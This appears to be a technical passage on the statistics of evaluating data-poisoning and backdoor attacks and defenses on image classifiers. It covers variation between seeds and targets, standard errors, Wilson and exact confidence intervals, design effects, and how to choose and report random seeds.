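Huang and colleagues' ablations of MetaPoison give some reason to think that an attacker has to prepare for the randomness in the victim's initial weights. Poisons crafted against one surrogate instead of 24 overfitted to that surrogate's weights and were ineffective on newly trained victims. Success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights during crafting raised the success rate from 51% to 60% over 100 victim runs. Huang and colleagues call this gain significant, but if each figure comes from 100 victims, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, so chance could explain the gain. The single-surrogate result is stronger evidence than this gain.

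Changing how the poisons were crafted visibly affected the results, unlike changing the seed. Huang and colleagues crafted 5,000 poisoned dog images together, then kept only the 500 based on the same images as an earlier 500 they had crafted as a separate set. The 500 from the larger set worked better, and this result again held across six seeds. They used subsets of this kind to vary the poison budget in their main experiments, so someone who reads "500 poisons" and crafts exactly 500 could get a lower success rate than the published one, whatever the seed.

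The effect of choosing different images to poison is harder to isolate, because Huang and colleagues always altered the first images of the class, and Schwarzschild and colleagues drew theirs at random along with everything else.

Data augmentation adds randomness and also changes an attack's average success rate. Huang and colleagues found that random crops and flips weakened MetaPoison somewhat, but not substantially. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, adding augmentation and data normalization together cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 42%. Two evaluators who use different augmentation settings can therefore get results that differ by far more than their seeds would explain.

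In transfer learning, reseeding the victim should matter less. With the usual loss function, training a single linear layer has no separate local minima for different runs to get stuck in, so with enough training, different starting weights should lead to nearly the same classifier. The randomness then comes from the pretrained feature extractor. Schwarzschild and colleagues' transfer benchmark uses one fixed extractor for all 100 white-box trials, so the standard error over those trials leaves out any variation between extractors.

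### Easy and hard targets

Huang and colleagues compared targets within one class pair by crafting poisoned frog images against each of the first 20 airplanes in CIFAR-10's test set. They trained 12 or 20 victim models per airplane (the paper's caption and text disagree). Success rates varied widely among the airplanes, and Huang and colleagues concluded that success depends more on the specific target than on the class pair.

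They also tried every class pair, with poisons in 10% of the training images. To keep the computation manageable, they shrank the training set to a tenth of CIFAR-10 and used five targets and two victims per target for each pair. The attack could work on every pair. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. Trucks also made the weakest poisons, while cars, cats, deer, frogs and horses tied for the strongest. The two pairs most common in earlier papers, dogs against birds and frogs against airplanes, were about average.

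These rankings of target classes are less reliable than one would expect from the number of victims, because Huang and colleagues used only the first five test images of each target class. The result for trucks combines nine poison classes and 90 victims but only five trucks. If individual targets differ as much as the 20 airplanes did, five unusually hard trucks could put the class at the bottom of the ranking.

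Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success rates "change dramatically under random class pair sampling". Their appendix supports a milder statement. They reran two attacks with the class pairs from the original papers and compared the results with their baselines, which use random pairs:

| Attack | Fixed pair | Success, fixed pair | Success, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Airplane target, frog poisons | 80% ± 4.0 | 92% ± 2.7 |
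| Convex polytope | Frog target, ship poisons | 83% ± 3.8 | 88% ± 3.3 |

The margins are one standard error. The 12-point difference for feature collision is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The 5-point difference for convex polytope is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Each attack did worse on the pair chosen for its original paper, so there is no sign here that those pairs were especially easy. The comparison is also weak evidence about the spread among pairs, since one pair can be near the average while others are far from it.

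It is less clear why some targets are harder to attack than others. Huang and colleagues suggest only that images of one class can have very different features. Under the threshold model, one plausible factor is how far a clean network's score for the target is from the attacker's label. In the experiment with 72 victims per budget, 0.5% poison lowered the average loss by about 12 and 5% poison lowered it by about 18. If the same poisons lowered the loss equally for every target, the smaller budget would succeed almost every time on a bird whose loss started at 6, and even the larger budget would fail on a bird whose loss started at 25. Real poisons are tailored to each target, so their effect is unlikely to be equal. An evaluator could still test the idea by recording each target's score in a few clean networks before crafting any poisons, which takes little compute.

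Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed that some attacks are narrowly fitted to their target image. They flipped the target horizontally at test time, without changing the poisons or the victim networks. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of convex polytope from 88% to 40%. The networks in these baselines were trained without augmentation, so they had not been trained to classify mirror images alike, and the drop might be smaller for networks trained with it. Even so, a finding that an airplane is easy to poison applies more to the exact image tested than to the airplane in it.

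### Backdoors usually repeat well, with exceptions

In a backdoor evaluation, the attacker chooses a trigger and a class rather than a single target. The choice of trigger can greatly affect the success rate. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the patch in the clean-label backdoor attack with one from another attack, shrunk to the same size, the success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the effect of seeds on the ASR. In their main experiments they trained each configuration once. As a check, they retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with four more seeds, using a ResNet-18 and triggers on 5% of the training images:

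| Attack | Trigger | ASR in the main experiment | Variation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 100% | Under 0.5 points |
| Blend | Image blended into the whole picture | 99.8% | Under 0.5 points |
| BppAttack | Slightly coarser color values | 99.8% | Under 0.5 points |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 98.5% | From 63.6% to 99.8% |

They also trained one model per attack with each of two other classes as the attacker's class, and the ASR changed by less than one point for all four attacks.

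WaNet's ASR has a range of 36 points between runs because the results for all triggered images depend on how well the network has learned the trigger. A network that learns it poorly fails to give the attacker's label to thousands of images at once. If each of 9,000 triggered images had an independent 90% chance of getting that label, the ASR would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, which is too small to explain the range. Clean accuracy is steadier because many of the flips in individual predictions cancel out when averaged over many images.

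Tajalli and colleagues don't give a cause for WaNet's instability. Warping may be harder to learn than the other triggers. Another possible cause is that their WaNet code adds the poisons batch by batch during training, so a new seed may also change which images carry the trigger, although BppAttack works batch by batch too and its results barely varied.

Nothing in the main experiment suggested this problem, since its ASR of 98.5% looks as reliable as the others. An evaluator who trained only that model, then tested a useless filter by retraining with a new seed, could have measured an ASR of 63.6% and concluded that the filter removed 35 points. A filter that works could likewise appear useless if the undefended model happened to be the one with the low ASR.

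Comparisons of architectures are uncertain for the same reason. Tajalli and colleagues ran WaNet once on ViT-Small, a transformer network, and it reached an ASR of only 22%, compared with 98.5% on ResNet-18. That gap is about twice the range they saw between seeds, so the architecture probably matters, but one run isn't enough to tell how much.

### Randomness from the defense and from the yardstick

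In the ten-trial experiment by Abad and colleagues, which used BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and 0.5% poison, the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses. They don't specify in their main text whether they trained a new poisoned model for each trial, so the fluctuations could come from the attack as well as from the defenses.

The attack itself is unlikely to explain the disagreement. With the same dataset, network and attack, Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.8% with 0.3% poison and 100% with 5%. These are single runs with a different codebase, but together with BadNets' stability across seeds on CIFAR-10, they suggest that the undefended backdoor's ASR is close to 100% in nearly every run. If so, most of the variation arises once a defense is applied.

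There may be a threshold here too. At 0.5% poison, the CIFAR-100 training set holds 250 poisoned images. Tajalli and colleagues got a nearly perfect backdoor at 0.3%, which is 150 images. A filter that catches 100 of the 250 would therefore barely change the ASR, while one that catches nearly all of them should stop the attack. Somewhere in between, catching a few more or a few fewer may decide whether the backdoor forms. The defense would then make the result of a stable attack depend on the seed, much as a small poison budget did for the bird.

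Repeated runs on one saved model, like those of Dunnett and colleagues, isolate the randomness of a post-training defense. They can't do this for a training-time defense, because the defense and the victim's training are one process. The best available option is to compare the spread of results among defended victims with the spread among undefended ones.

Even a fixed model can get different scores if the measurement is random. Tajalli and colleagues computed some of their metrics on a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional picture of the network's features that depends on random starting positions. Redrawing the map changed one of these metrics by 12 to 14% but hardly affected its ranking of the attacks.

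Tajalli and colleagues used that metric and five others to measure how visible a backdoor is to someone who inspects the trained model. They recomputed all six for the four attacks and five seeds described above. The table gives the median over attacks of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It also gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two seeds rank the attacks in the same order, −1 if they reverse it, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

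| Metric | What it measures | Variation across seeds | Agreement of rankings (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | How cleanly poisoned and clean images form separate clusters | 2.9% | 0.60 |
| CDBI | Overlap with clean images, class by class | 6.0% | 0.27 |
| DSWD | Shift between the features of triggered and clean images | 1.4% | 0.33 |
| UCLC | Largest influence of a single channel on later layers | 16.6% | −0.07 |
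| TAC | Change in activations when the trigger appears | 16.5% | 0.67 |
| TUP | Trigger response and channel influence combined | 6.9% | 1.00 |

Low variation did not guarantee a stable ranking. DSWD varied least across seeds, but its ranking of the attacks still changed because three of them had such close values, all between 1.90 and 2.11. UCLC's rankings changed so much that the order under one seed was almost no help in predicting the order under another. TAC varied as much as UCLC, but its ranking stayed mostly the same because the attacks' values were further apart.

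WaNet's failures also affected these measurements. Its TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with a weak backdoor, compared with 8.9 to 9.6 in the others. A reader who saw only the two lower values might think the backdoor was well hidden, when the network had in fact learned it less well.

### When a new seed changes the conclusion

The success rate tends to vary little between seeds when the attack is far from the threshold between failure and success. An attack with ample poison and an easily learned trigger succeeds almost every time, and a very weak one almost never does. The variation is large for targets near the decision boundary, small poison budgets, triggers that the network learns only in some runs, and defenses that remove part of the attack. Many interesting results in defense papers fall into this second group, because a defense that weakens a strong attack moves it towards the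 threshold. The success rate from one run doesn't reliably show which group a setup belongs to, as WaNet demonstrated.

Whether the variation changes a conclusion also depends on the size of the difference under study. Tajalli and colleagues had found that Adap-Patch was the hardest attack to see in the network's features and Grond the hardest to see in its weights. Under their strictest filter for successful attacks, each finding came from a single trained model. They retrained each attack 14 times on CIFAR-10, across three choices of the attacker's class, and compared the 15 runs of each with 28 models of the four attacks in the seed experiment.

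All 15 Grond runs and 13 of the 15 Adap-Patch runs reached an ASR of at least 80%, and the weakest Adap-Patch run reached 71.5%. Adap-Patch's CDBI, for which higher values mean a better-hidden backdoor, varied more than sevenfold between runs, from 1.42 to 10.76. Every run still supported the original finding, because the best of the 28 comparison models scored only 0.73. Grond's TUP, for which lower is better, stayed between 1.68 and 1.87, against 3.61 for the best comparison model. On DSWD and TAC, the two attacks' values overlapped with those of the comparison models, so a single run could have ranked either attack above or below them.

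## How many targets and how many retrainings to run

A success rate measured on a limited number of victim models will differ somewhat from the rate that endless repetition would give. The likely size of this error depends on the number of independent trials and, when several victims train on the same poisoned dataset, on how much success varies between targets.

### The standard error of one success rate

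The standard error of a success rate p over N independent trials, each with a single victim, is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The formula reproduces the error that Schwarzschild and colleagues report for feature collision's baseline rate, 92.00% ± 2.71 from 100 trials.

The ± in their results is one standard error, not a 95% confidence interval. When N is large and the rate isn't close to 0% or 100%, a measured rate falls within one standard error of the true rate about 68% of the time, and within 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time. For the baseline, one standard error either side gives 89.3% to 94.7%, while the 95% confidence interval is 86.7% to 97.3%.

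Schwarzschild and colleagues criticized early attack papers for running so few trials. For a measured rate of 50%, the 95% margin is ±18 points with the 30 trials in the feature collision paper, ±14 with the 50 in the convex polytope paper, and ±31 with the ten that the hidden-trigger backdoor paper ran on CIFAR-10. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

Schwarzschild and colleagues call their 100 trials a compromise between thoroughness and practicality. At a success rate of 50%, 100 trials give a 95% margin of about ±10 points. In the 25 trials of their from-scratch TinyImageNet benchmark, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and Witches' Brew 32%. The 95% margins on those rates are ±19 and ±18 points, which is too wide to tell which attack is stronger.

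### Rates near 0% and 100%

The formula is unreliable when an attack almost always or almost never succeeds, and a good defense should make success rare. If no trial succeeds, p and the standard error are both zero, whether the evaluator ran one trial or 1,000. With one, two or three successes in 20 trials, the 95% interval extends below zero. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by resampling the observed results, has the same problem, because resampling 20 failures yields only failures.

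Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated this problem for small language-model benchmarks, where the same statistics apply. They drew true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, generated sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 yes-or-no results from each, and counted how often a confidence interval contained the true rate. With 100 results, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

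That figure is an average over all true rates, and the interval does much worse when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, an attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of no successes in 20 trials, and the usual interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. For this attack and number of trials, the interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

There are two standard remedies. The Wilson interval uses the standard error that would apply at each candidate for the true rate, instead of the one computed from the measured rate. It includes every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate p. Solving for the two limits gives

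[p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the true success rate at which the observed number of successes or fewer would occur with probability 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the observed number or more would occur with probability 2.5%. With zero successes in N trials, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/N), and with N successes the lower limit is 0.025^(1/N).

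| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 2 of 20 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 92 of 100 | 86.7% to 97.3% | 85.0% to 95.9% | 84.8% to 96.5% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. For an attack with a true rate of 5% and 20 trials, the exact interval contains the true rate 98% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all rates are equally likely, because both come close to 95% on average without the extra width. The exact interval is arguably better for claiming that a defense keeps an attack below some rate, since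 it tends to err on the cautious side. SciPy, a free Python library, computes both the Wilson and the exact interval from the number of successes and trials.

Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid error bars of zero more simply. When an attack has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, they calculate the standard error as if p were 1/2, which gives the largest possible value. Their results therefore include entries such as 0.0 ± 5.00 for 100 trials and 0.0 ± 10.0 for 25. This rule prevents false certainty but discards much of the information in the data. Zero successes in 100 trials give an exact upper limit of 3.6%, whereas 1.96 standard errors of 5 points would allow almost 10%.

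### Twenty trials for one defended result

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, tested a defense that crafts poisons during training and adds them to the training batches, so that the network learns to resist them. They measured most success rates over 20 trials. Each trial had its own random target or trigger, attacker's class, images to poison and initial weights. They used the same 20 sets of random choices throughout.

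Computing time explains the small number of trials. In the most compute-intensive setting, the attacker first trains a network with the defense to craft poisons against it, which takes a little over four hours on one GPU. Crafting the poisons adds about five minutes, and the victim's defended training takes another four hours. Each trial therefore takes roughly eight GPU-hours, and a success rate measured over 20 trials takes 160.

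Gradient matching succeeded in 18 of 20 trials (90%) against undefended victims trained from scratch and in none of 20 against defended ones. The exact confidence intervals are 68% to 99% without the defense and 0% to 17% with it. The defense therefore made a large difference, but the data can't distinguish a defense that always stops the attack from one that lets it through once in six attempts. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would fail in all 20 trials about 12% of the time.

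An evaluator who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, which lowers the limit for 20 failures from 17% to 14%. With the two-sided interval, it takes 72 trials with no successes to lower the upper limit to 5% and 368 to lower it to 1%. At eight hours per trial, 72 trials take 24 days on one GPU and 368 take four months.

The published error bars make the zeros look more certain than they are. When all trials had the same outcome, the defense paper gives a "worst-case error estimate" of 5.59 points, so the defended result appears as 0.00% ± 5.59. The largest possible standard error for 20 trials is √(0.25/20), or 11.18 points, which is twice as large. The 5.59 probably comes from dividing 0.25, instead of its square root, by √20.

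Some of the other rates appear to come from fewer than 20 trials. MetaPoison's success rate against the defense was 10.00% ± 9.49, which fits one success in ten. This matches the ten ready-made MetaPoison datasets that Geiping and colleagues downloaded, each targeting a bird that the attacker wanted labeled as a dog. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate of up to 45%, and the result covers only one class pair. Bullseye Polytope's rate of 8.33% ± 7.98 likewise fits one success in 12.

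### When several victims share a target

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues measured a success rate of 32.50% ± 12.27 across ten targets with eight victims each, using poisons crafted without data augmentation and tested on victims that used it. Eighty independent runs would have given a standard error of √(0.325 × 0.675/80), or 5.2 percentage points. The published standard error is larger because they averaged the eight outcomes for each target and computed the error from the ten averages. This is the right approach because victims attacked through the same poisons tend to have similar outcomes.

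The effect of this grouping follows from a short calculation. Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0, so that a single run has variance p(1 − p). Suppose that runs with different targets are uncorrelated and that two runs with the same target have correlation ρ. With T targets and R retrainings per target, every run shares its target with R − 1 others, so the total number of successes has variance

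T × R × p(1 − p) + T × R × (R − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p)

Dividing by (T × R)² gives the variance of the measured rate:

[p(1 − p) / (T × R)] × [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

The factor 1 + (R − 1)ρ is the design effect, the ratio of the variance with grouped runs to the variance with independent runs. The correlation ρ is also the share of the total variance that comes from the choice of target. If retraining causes all the variation, ρ is 0 and the design effect is 1. If the attack always succeeds on some targets and never on the others, ρ is 1 and the design effect is R, so the extra retrainings add no information about the average rate.

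For the published result, the design effect is (12.27/5.24)², or about 5.5. With R = 8, the correlation is (5.5 − 1)/7, or about 0.64. The effective sample size is 80/5.5, so the 80 runs are as informative as about 15 independent runs. A correlation of 0.64 implies that success rates for individual targets vary with a standard deviation of about 38 points.

The same calculation for other ResNet-18 results in *Witches' Brew*, all from 80 victims, gives very different values:

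| Attack | Published rate | Standard error if independent | Design effect | Correlation ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, crafted on eight networks | 78.75% ± 11.77 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.80 | 12 |
| Gradient matching, crafted without augmentation | 32.50% ± 12.27 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 0.64 | 15 |
| Gradient matching, crafted with augmentation | 91.25% ± 6.14 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.40 | 21 |
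| Gradient matching, in the comparison with other attacks | 90.00% ± 3.87 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 60 |
| MetaPoison | 42.50% ± 8.33 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 35 |

The 91.25% and 90.00% results seem to come from the same settings, but their estimated correlations are 0.40 and 0.05. Ten targets are too few to estimate a correlation accurately, so evaluators should plan new experiments around a range of values rather than a single estimate.

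The published standard errors also seem to be about 5% too small. Another result in the paper, 1.25% ± 1.19, must come from one success in 80 runs, and its error matches only if Geiping and colleagues divided by ten instead of nine when calculating the variance of the ten averages. For the 32.50% rate, dividing by nine raises the standard error to 12.9 points, the design effect to about 6.1 and the correlation to about 0.73.

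A 95% interval based on ten averages also needs a larger multiplier than 1.96, because ten values give only a rough estimate of the spread. The t-distribution, which accounts for this, gives 2.26. The interval for the attack's success rate is then 32.5 ± 29 points, or roughly 3% to 62%. Treating the 80 runs as independent would have given 22% to 43%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped benchmark questions and found that, with little data, even intervals from standard errors that correctly account for grouping contained the true rate too rarely. They favor Bayesian methods, which can assign each group its own success rate. The effective sample size can also be used in the Wilson formula. With 15 in place of 80, the interval for the rate of 32.5% runs from about 14% to 58%.

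*Witches' Brew* also reports a rate of 100.00% ± 0.00 for victims trained without data augmentation. All 80 victims gave the target the attacker's label, so the averages for the ten targets were identical and their standard error was zero. If the 80 successes were independent, the exact lower confidence limit would be 95.5%. But because the outcomes didn't vary, we can't tell from these data how strongly they depend on the target. If the attack either always or never works on a given target, the experiment amounts to only ten trials, and the lower limit drops to 69%. Even if the attack always failed on 31% of targets, there would be a 2.5% chance that ten randomly chosen targets were all vulnerable.

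Grouping can also go unnoticed when several architectures are trained on the same poisoned dataset. In the from-scratch benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the average of 26.0% ± 4.38 for Witches' Brew covers 300 victims, three per poisoned dataset, but the standard error matches N = 100, the number of poisoned datasets. In the black-box transfer benchmark, Bullseye Polytope's 8.5% ± 1.97 covers two victims per poisoned dataset, and the standard error matches N = 200, which treats all the victims as independent. Counting poisoned datasets is safer when the correlation is unknown, although it overstates the error if victims of different architectures often disagree.

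The same mistake can occur in language-model tests when several questions are about the same passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) finds that accounting for this grouping can more than triple the standard error, and recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. A poisoning paper can do the equivalent by reporting "10 targets × 8 retrainings" rather than "80 runs".

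### Dividing a budget between targets and retrainings

If crafting poisons for each target takes a long time, training several victims on the same poisons may be better than crafting for more targets. The best split depends on the crafting time K per target, the training time V per victim (including any time the defense adds), and how much results vary between targets and between retrainings on the same poisons.

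Let σ_b² be the variance of the success rate between targets, and σ_w² the average variance between retrainings for one target. The measured rate then has variance

(σ_b² + σ_w²/R) / T

and the experiment takes T × (K + R × V) of GPU time. For a fixed total budget B, the number of targets is T = B/(K + R × V). Substituting this into the variance gives

(σ_b² + σ_w²/R) × (K + R × V) / B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only two terms that depend on R. The term σ_b² × V × R grows with the number of retrainings, because they take up time that could have gone into new targets. The term σ_w² × K/R shrinks, because more retrainings share the crafting time. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

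R = √((K/V) × (σ_w²/σ_b²))

The ratio σ_w²/σ_b² equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is about 0.56 for a correlation of 0.64. Crafting with gradient matching takes roughly half as long as training a victim for 40 epochs, so the formula gives R = √(0.5 × 0.56), or about 0.5. Every target needs at least one victim, so the best choice is one retraining per target. Crafting with MetaPoison takes about as many epochs as 222 of these training runs, so R is √(222 × 0.56), or about 11 retrainings per target.

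The next table shows how much more GPU time other choices need for the same standard error, compared with the best choice in each column. It assumes a correlation of 0.64.

| Retrainings per target | Crafting takes half a training | Crafting takes 222 trainings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 1.01 |
| 11 | 5.2 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 1.02 |

When crafting is slow, any number of retrainings from 8 to 20 per target is within 2% of the best result, but running only one wastes a good deal of crafting time. When crafting is fast, GPU time is better used on more targets than on additional retrainings. *Witches' Brew* uses ten targets with eight retrainings each, which takes as long as about 85 trainings. The same time would cover 56 targets with one retraining each, which would lower the standard error for the 32.5% rate from 12.3 percentage points to 6.3. Running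 one retraining per target also makes the trials independent, so the Wilson and exact intervals apply without adjustment.

The best number of retrainings per target rises when retraining causes more of the variation. With a correlation of 0.05, the lowest value in the *Witches' Brew* results, the formula gives about three retrainings per target even when crafting takes little compute. MetaPoison's estimated correlation of 0.18 gives about 32 retrainings rather than 11, although using 11 would need only about 14% more GPU time for the same precision. An evaluator with no estimate could run a pilot of perhaps ten targets with two or three retrainings each, then choose R for the main experiment. The pilot needs at least two retrainings per target because the evaluator can't tell from a single outcome how much retraining contributes to the variation.

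The adaptive tests in Geiping and colleagues' 2021 defense paper are consistent with this logic. The attacker's preparation takes about as long as training the defended victim, so K/V is close to 1. With a correlation of 0.64, the formula gives R = 0.75, which again means one retraining per target. The 20 trials are a small sample, but they use the available GPU time well.

Evaluators who download poisoned datasets spend no time crafting them, so they should train on every dataset once before repeating any. After that, more retrainings can reduce only the part of the error that comes from training. For ten datasets, an average rate of 32.5% and a correlation of 0.64, going from eight retrainings per dataset to 1,000 would lower the standard error only from 12.3 points to 11.9.

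Repeating the training on one poisoned dataset does not measure variation between targets, however many times it is done. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues uploaded a single poisoned ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models on customers' data, and had it train five models. One of the five ranked the attacker's label first for the target, a photograph of an otter. This shows that the attack can work on a commercial system, but the rate of one in five applies only to that target.

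### Many test images from one model

In a backdoor evaluation, the triggered images tested on one model form a group, just as victims that share a target do. The number of trained models therefore replaces T, and the number of images per model replaces R.

In each of 20 trials in the 2021 defense paper, Geiping and colleagues trained a model on data poisoned with a 4-by-4-pixel patch trigger and tested it on 1,000 triggered images. With a random checkerboard trigger and no defense, the average ASR was 69.89% ± 4.47. If all 20,000 images had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.3 points. The design effect is about 190, so the 20,000 images were as informative as roughly 105 independent ones.

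Multiplying 4.47 by √20 shows that the ASR varied between trials with a standard deviation of about 20 points. (The trials also differed in the attacker's class and the poisoned images, so not all of this comes from retraining.) Using that value, an evaluator can calculate what different designs would achieve:

| Models | Triggered images per model | Standard error of the average ASR |
|---|---|---|
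| 1 | 1,000 | 20.0 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 20.0 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 9.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4.5 points |

With one model, going from 1,000 to 10,000 test images makes no visible difference to the error. Testing ten models on 100 images each makes the error less than a third as large, with a tenth as many test images. Extra images can't replace extra models, but there is no reason to use fewer images than are available, because running a trained network on an image takes almost no time.

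Defended models can vary even more. With differentially private training, the average ASR for the same trigger was 50.24% ± 9.41. If this came from 20 trials, the standard deviation between models was about 42 points. That is close to the maximum for rates averaging 50%, which is slightly above 50 points, so the models must have been split between strong and weak backdoors. The average then describes few of the individual models, so reporting each model's ASR would be more useful.

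Another defense, which optimizes artificial trigger patches during training, has a published result of 62.70% ± 12.28. That standard error is too large for 20 trials with that average, even if every model had an ASR of either 0% or 100%, so the figure must come from at most 16 trials. There may have been fewer trials because a run of this defense took six hours, compared with 17 minutes for an undefended one.

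The number of models a backdoor evaluation needs depends on the attack. Tajalli and colleagues found WaNet's ASR far less stable across seeds than BadNets' ASR. A 95% interval based on the t-distribution uses a multiplier of 4.3 with three models and 2.8 with five. The standard error also shrinks with more models, so the interval with five is about half as wide as with three.

### Margins for common numbers of trials

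The table below applies to independent trials with a yes-or-no outcome. Each margin is half the width of the 95% Wilson interval, which is centered on the measured rate only when that rate is 50%. The last column gives the exact upper limit when no trial succeeds. For grouped runs, the effective sample size replaces the number of trials, so the 80 victims behind the 32.5% rate in *Witches' Brew* fall between the rows for 10 and 20.

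| Independent trials | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin at 50% | 95% margin at 10% or 90% | Upper limit after zero successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | ±26.3 points | ±19.3 points | 30.8% |
| 20 | 11.2 points | ±20.1 points | ±13.7 points | 16.8% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.4 points | ±8.5 points | 7.1% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.6 points | ±6.0 points | 3.6% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 points | ±3.0 points | 0.9% |

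## Choosing, fixing and reporting random seeds

A program that starts from the same seed draws the same sequence of random numbers every time. An evaluator can therefore record the seed and later recover the same targets, initial weights or order of training images, provided the program still uses the sequence in the same way.

### What the same seed does and doesn't repeat

Small changes to the code can break that condition. Suppose a program uses one generator to draw the victim's initial weights and then shuffle the training images. If someone adds a defense that takes 100 random numbers from that generator first, the victim begins with different weights even though the logged seed is the same. A new library version can also change the order of the images if its developers change how it turns random numbers into a shuffle. Moving from the CPU to a GPU can change the random numbers too,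 because PyTorch, a widely used training library, has separate generators for the two.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends setting the seed separately in Python, NumPy and PyTorch, including on every GPU. It also shows how to make PyTorch prefer deterministic operations, but warns that this can slow training and may not cover every operation. For reproducibility, it requires that others can trace the experiment, that the researchers have measured the variation, and that the conclusions don't depend on one hidden seed. It doesn't require results to be identical down to the last bit.

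Some setups can repeat a training run exactly. The software behind *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a study of how the order of training examples affects learning, reproduces runs bit for bit. It also isolates the code that computes metrics, so recording an extra measurement doesn't change the training run.

However, a fixed seed can hide faults in the code. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) cites a 2022 study of 114 machine-learning projects on GitHub, which found more than 400 software tests that failed when the seed changed.

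### Four seeds instead of one

With a single seed for the whole experiment, an evaluator can't change one source of randomness at a time. Four separate seeds make this possible:

| Seed | What it fixes | What changing only this seed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Target, class pair and images to poison | Whether the result holds for other targets (each draw needs new poisons) |
| Crafting | Random starting points and surrogate networks | Whether the attack finds equally strong poisons each time |
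| Victim | Initial weights, batch order and augmentation | How often one poisoned dataset works |
| Defense | Its sample of clean images, its added noise or the start of its search | Whether the defense repeats on the same poisons or the same saved model |

Giving the defense its own random number generator also keeps it from accidentally changing the victim's random numbers. But training runs with and without a defense can still differ when the victim seed is the same. For example, a filter that removes 500 of 50,000 images leaves 49,500 to shuffle, so the batches differ from the first step and only the initial weights stay the same.

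Seeds made by counting can overlap. If the first trial trains eight victims with seeds 1 to 8 and the second uses seeds 2 to 9, seven victims in each trial start from the same weights as a victim in the other. It is safer to compute each seed from the experiment's main seed, the trial number and what the seed is used for, and NumPy has a tool for this. Adding a 21st trial then leaves the first 20 unchanged.

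Researchers sometimes deliberately use one seed for two purposes. In part of *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), the same seed controls how the data is split and how a small classifier starts its training. The spread over three seeds therefore combines variation from both sources, which is the quantity required for that experiment. The paper states this, and its table of seeds also lists the runs where the classifier's seed was not set.

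### Fixed draws, and the ten trials of Witches' Brew

The fixed draws in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues remove one source of variation, since an attack can't come out ahead because it happened to get easier targets. (Shared trials also permit more sensitive paired tests.)

When a benchmark fixes its random seeds, methods can become fitted to the particular draws those seeds produce. A developer who keeps adjusting a defense until it does well on ten known targets may have found settings that suit only those ten.

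Geiping and colleagues guarded against this in *Witches' Brew*. They tuned their attack on CIFAR-10 with seeds from 1000000000 to 1111111111 and evaluated it with seeds from 2000000000 to 2111111111. Each evaluation seed turns one more zero of the previous seed into a one, so the pattern left them little room to pick favorable numbers. They ran different methods with the same seeds and published the resulting trials:

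| Target class | Attacker's label | Number of the target image |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Frog | 8745 |
| Frog | Truck | 1565 |
| Frog | Bird | 2138 |
| Airplane | Dog | 5036 |
| Airplane | Ship | 1183 |
| Cat | Airplane | 7352 |
| Automobile | Frog | 3544 |
| Truck | Cat | 3676 |
| Automobile | Ship | 9882 |
| Automobile | Cat | 3028 |

The image numbers follow the standard order of CIFAR-10's test set, so another researcher can find the same target without reproducing the random draw. The paper's caption wrongly attributes these trials to the ImageNet experiments.

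The ten trials cover ten of the 90 ordered class pairs. Bird, deer, horse and ship are never the target class, and deer and horse don't appear in either role. Missing four target classes is normal for a sample of ten, since ten draws miss 3.5 of the ten classes on average if every class is equally likely. Even 100 draws would leave about 29 of the 90 pairs untested.

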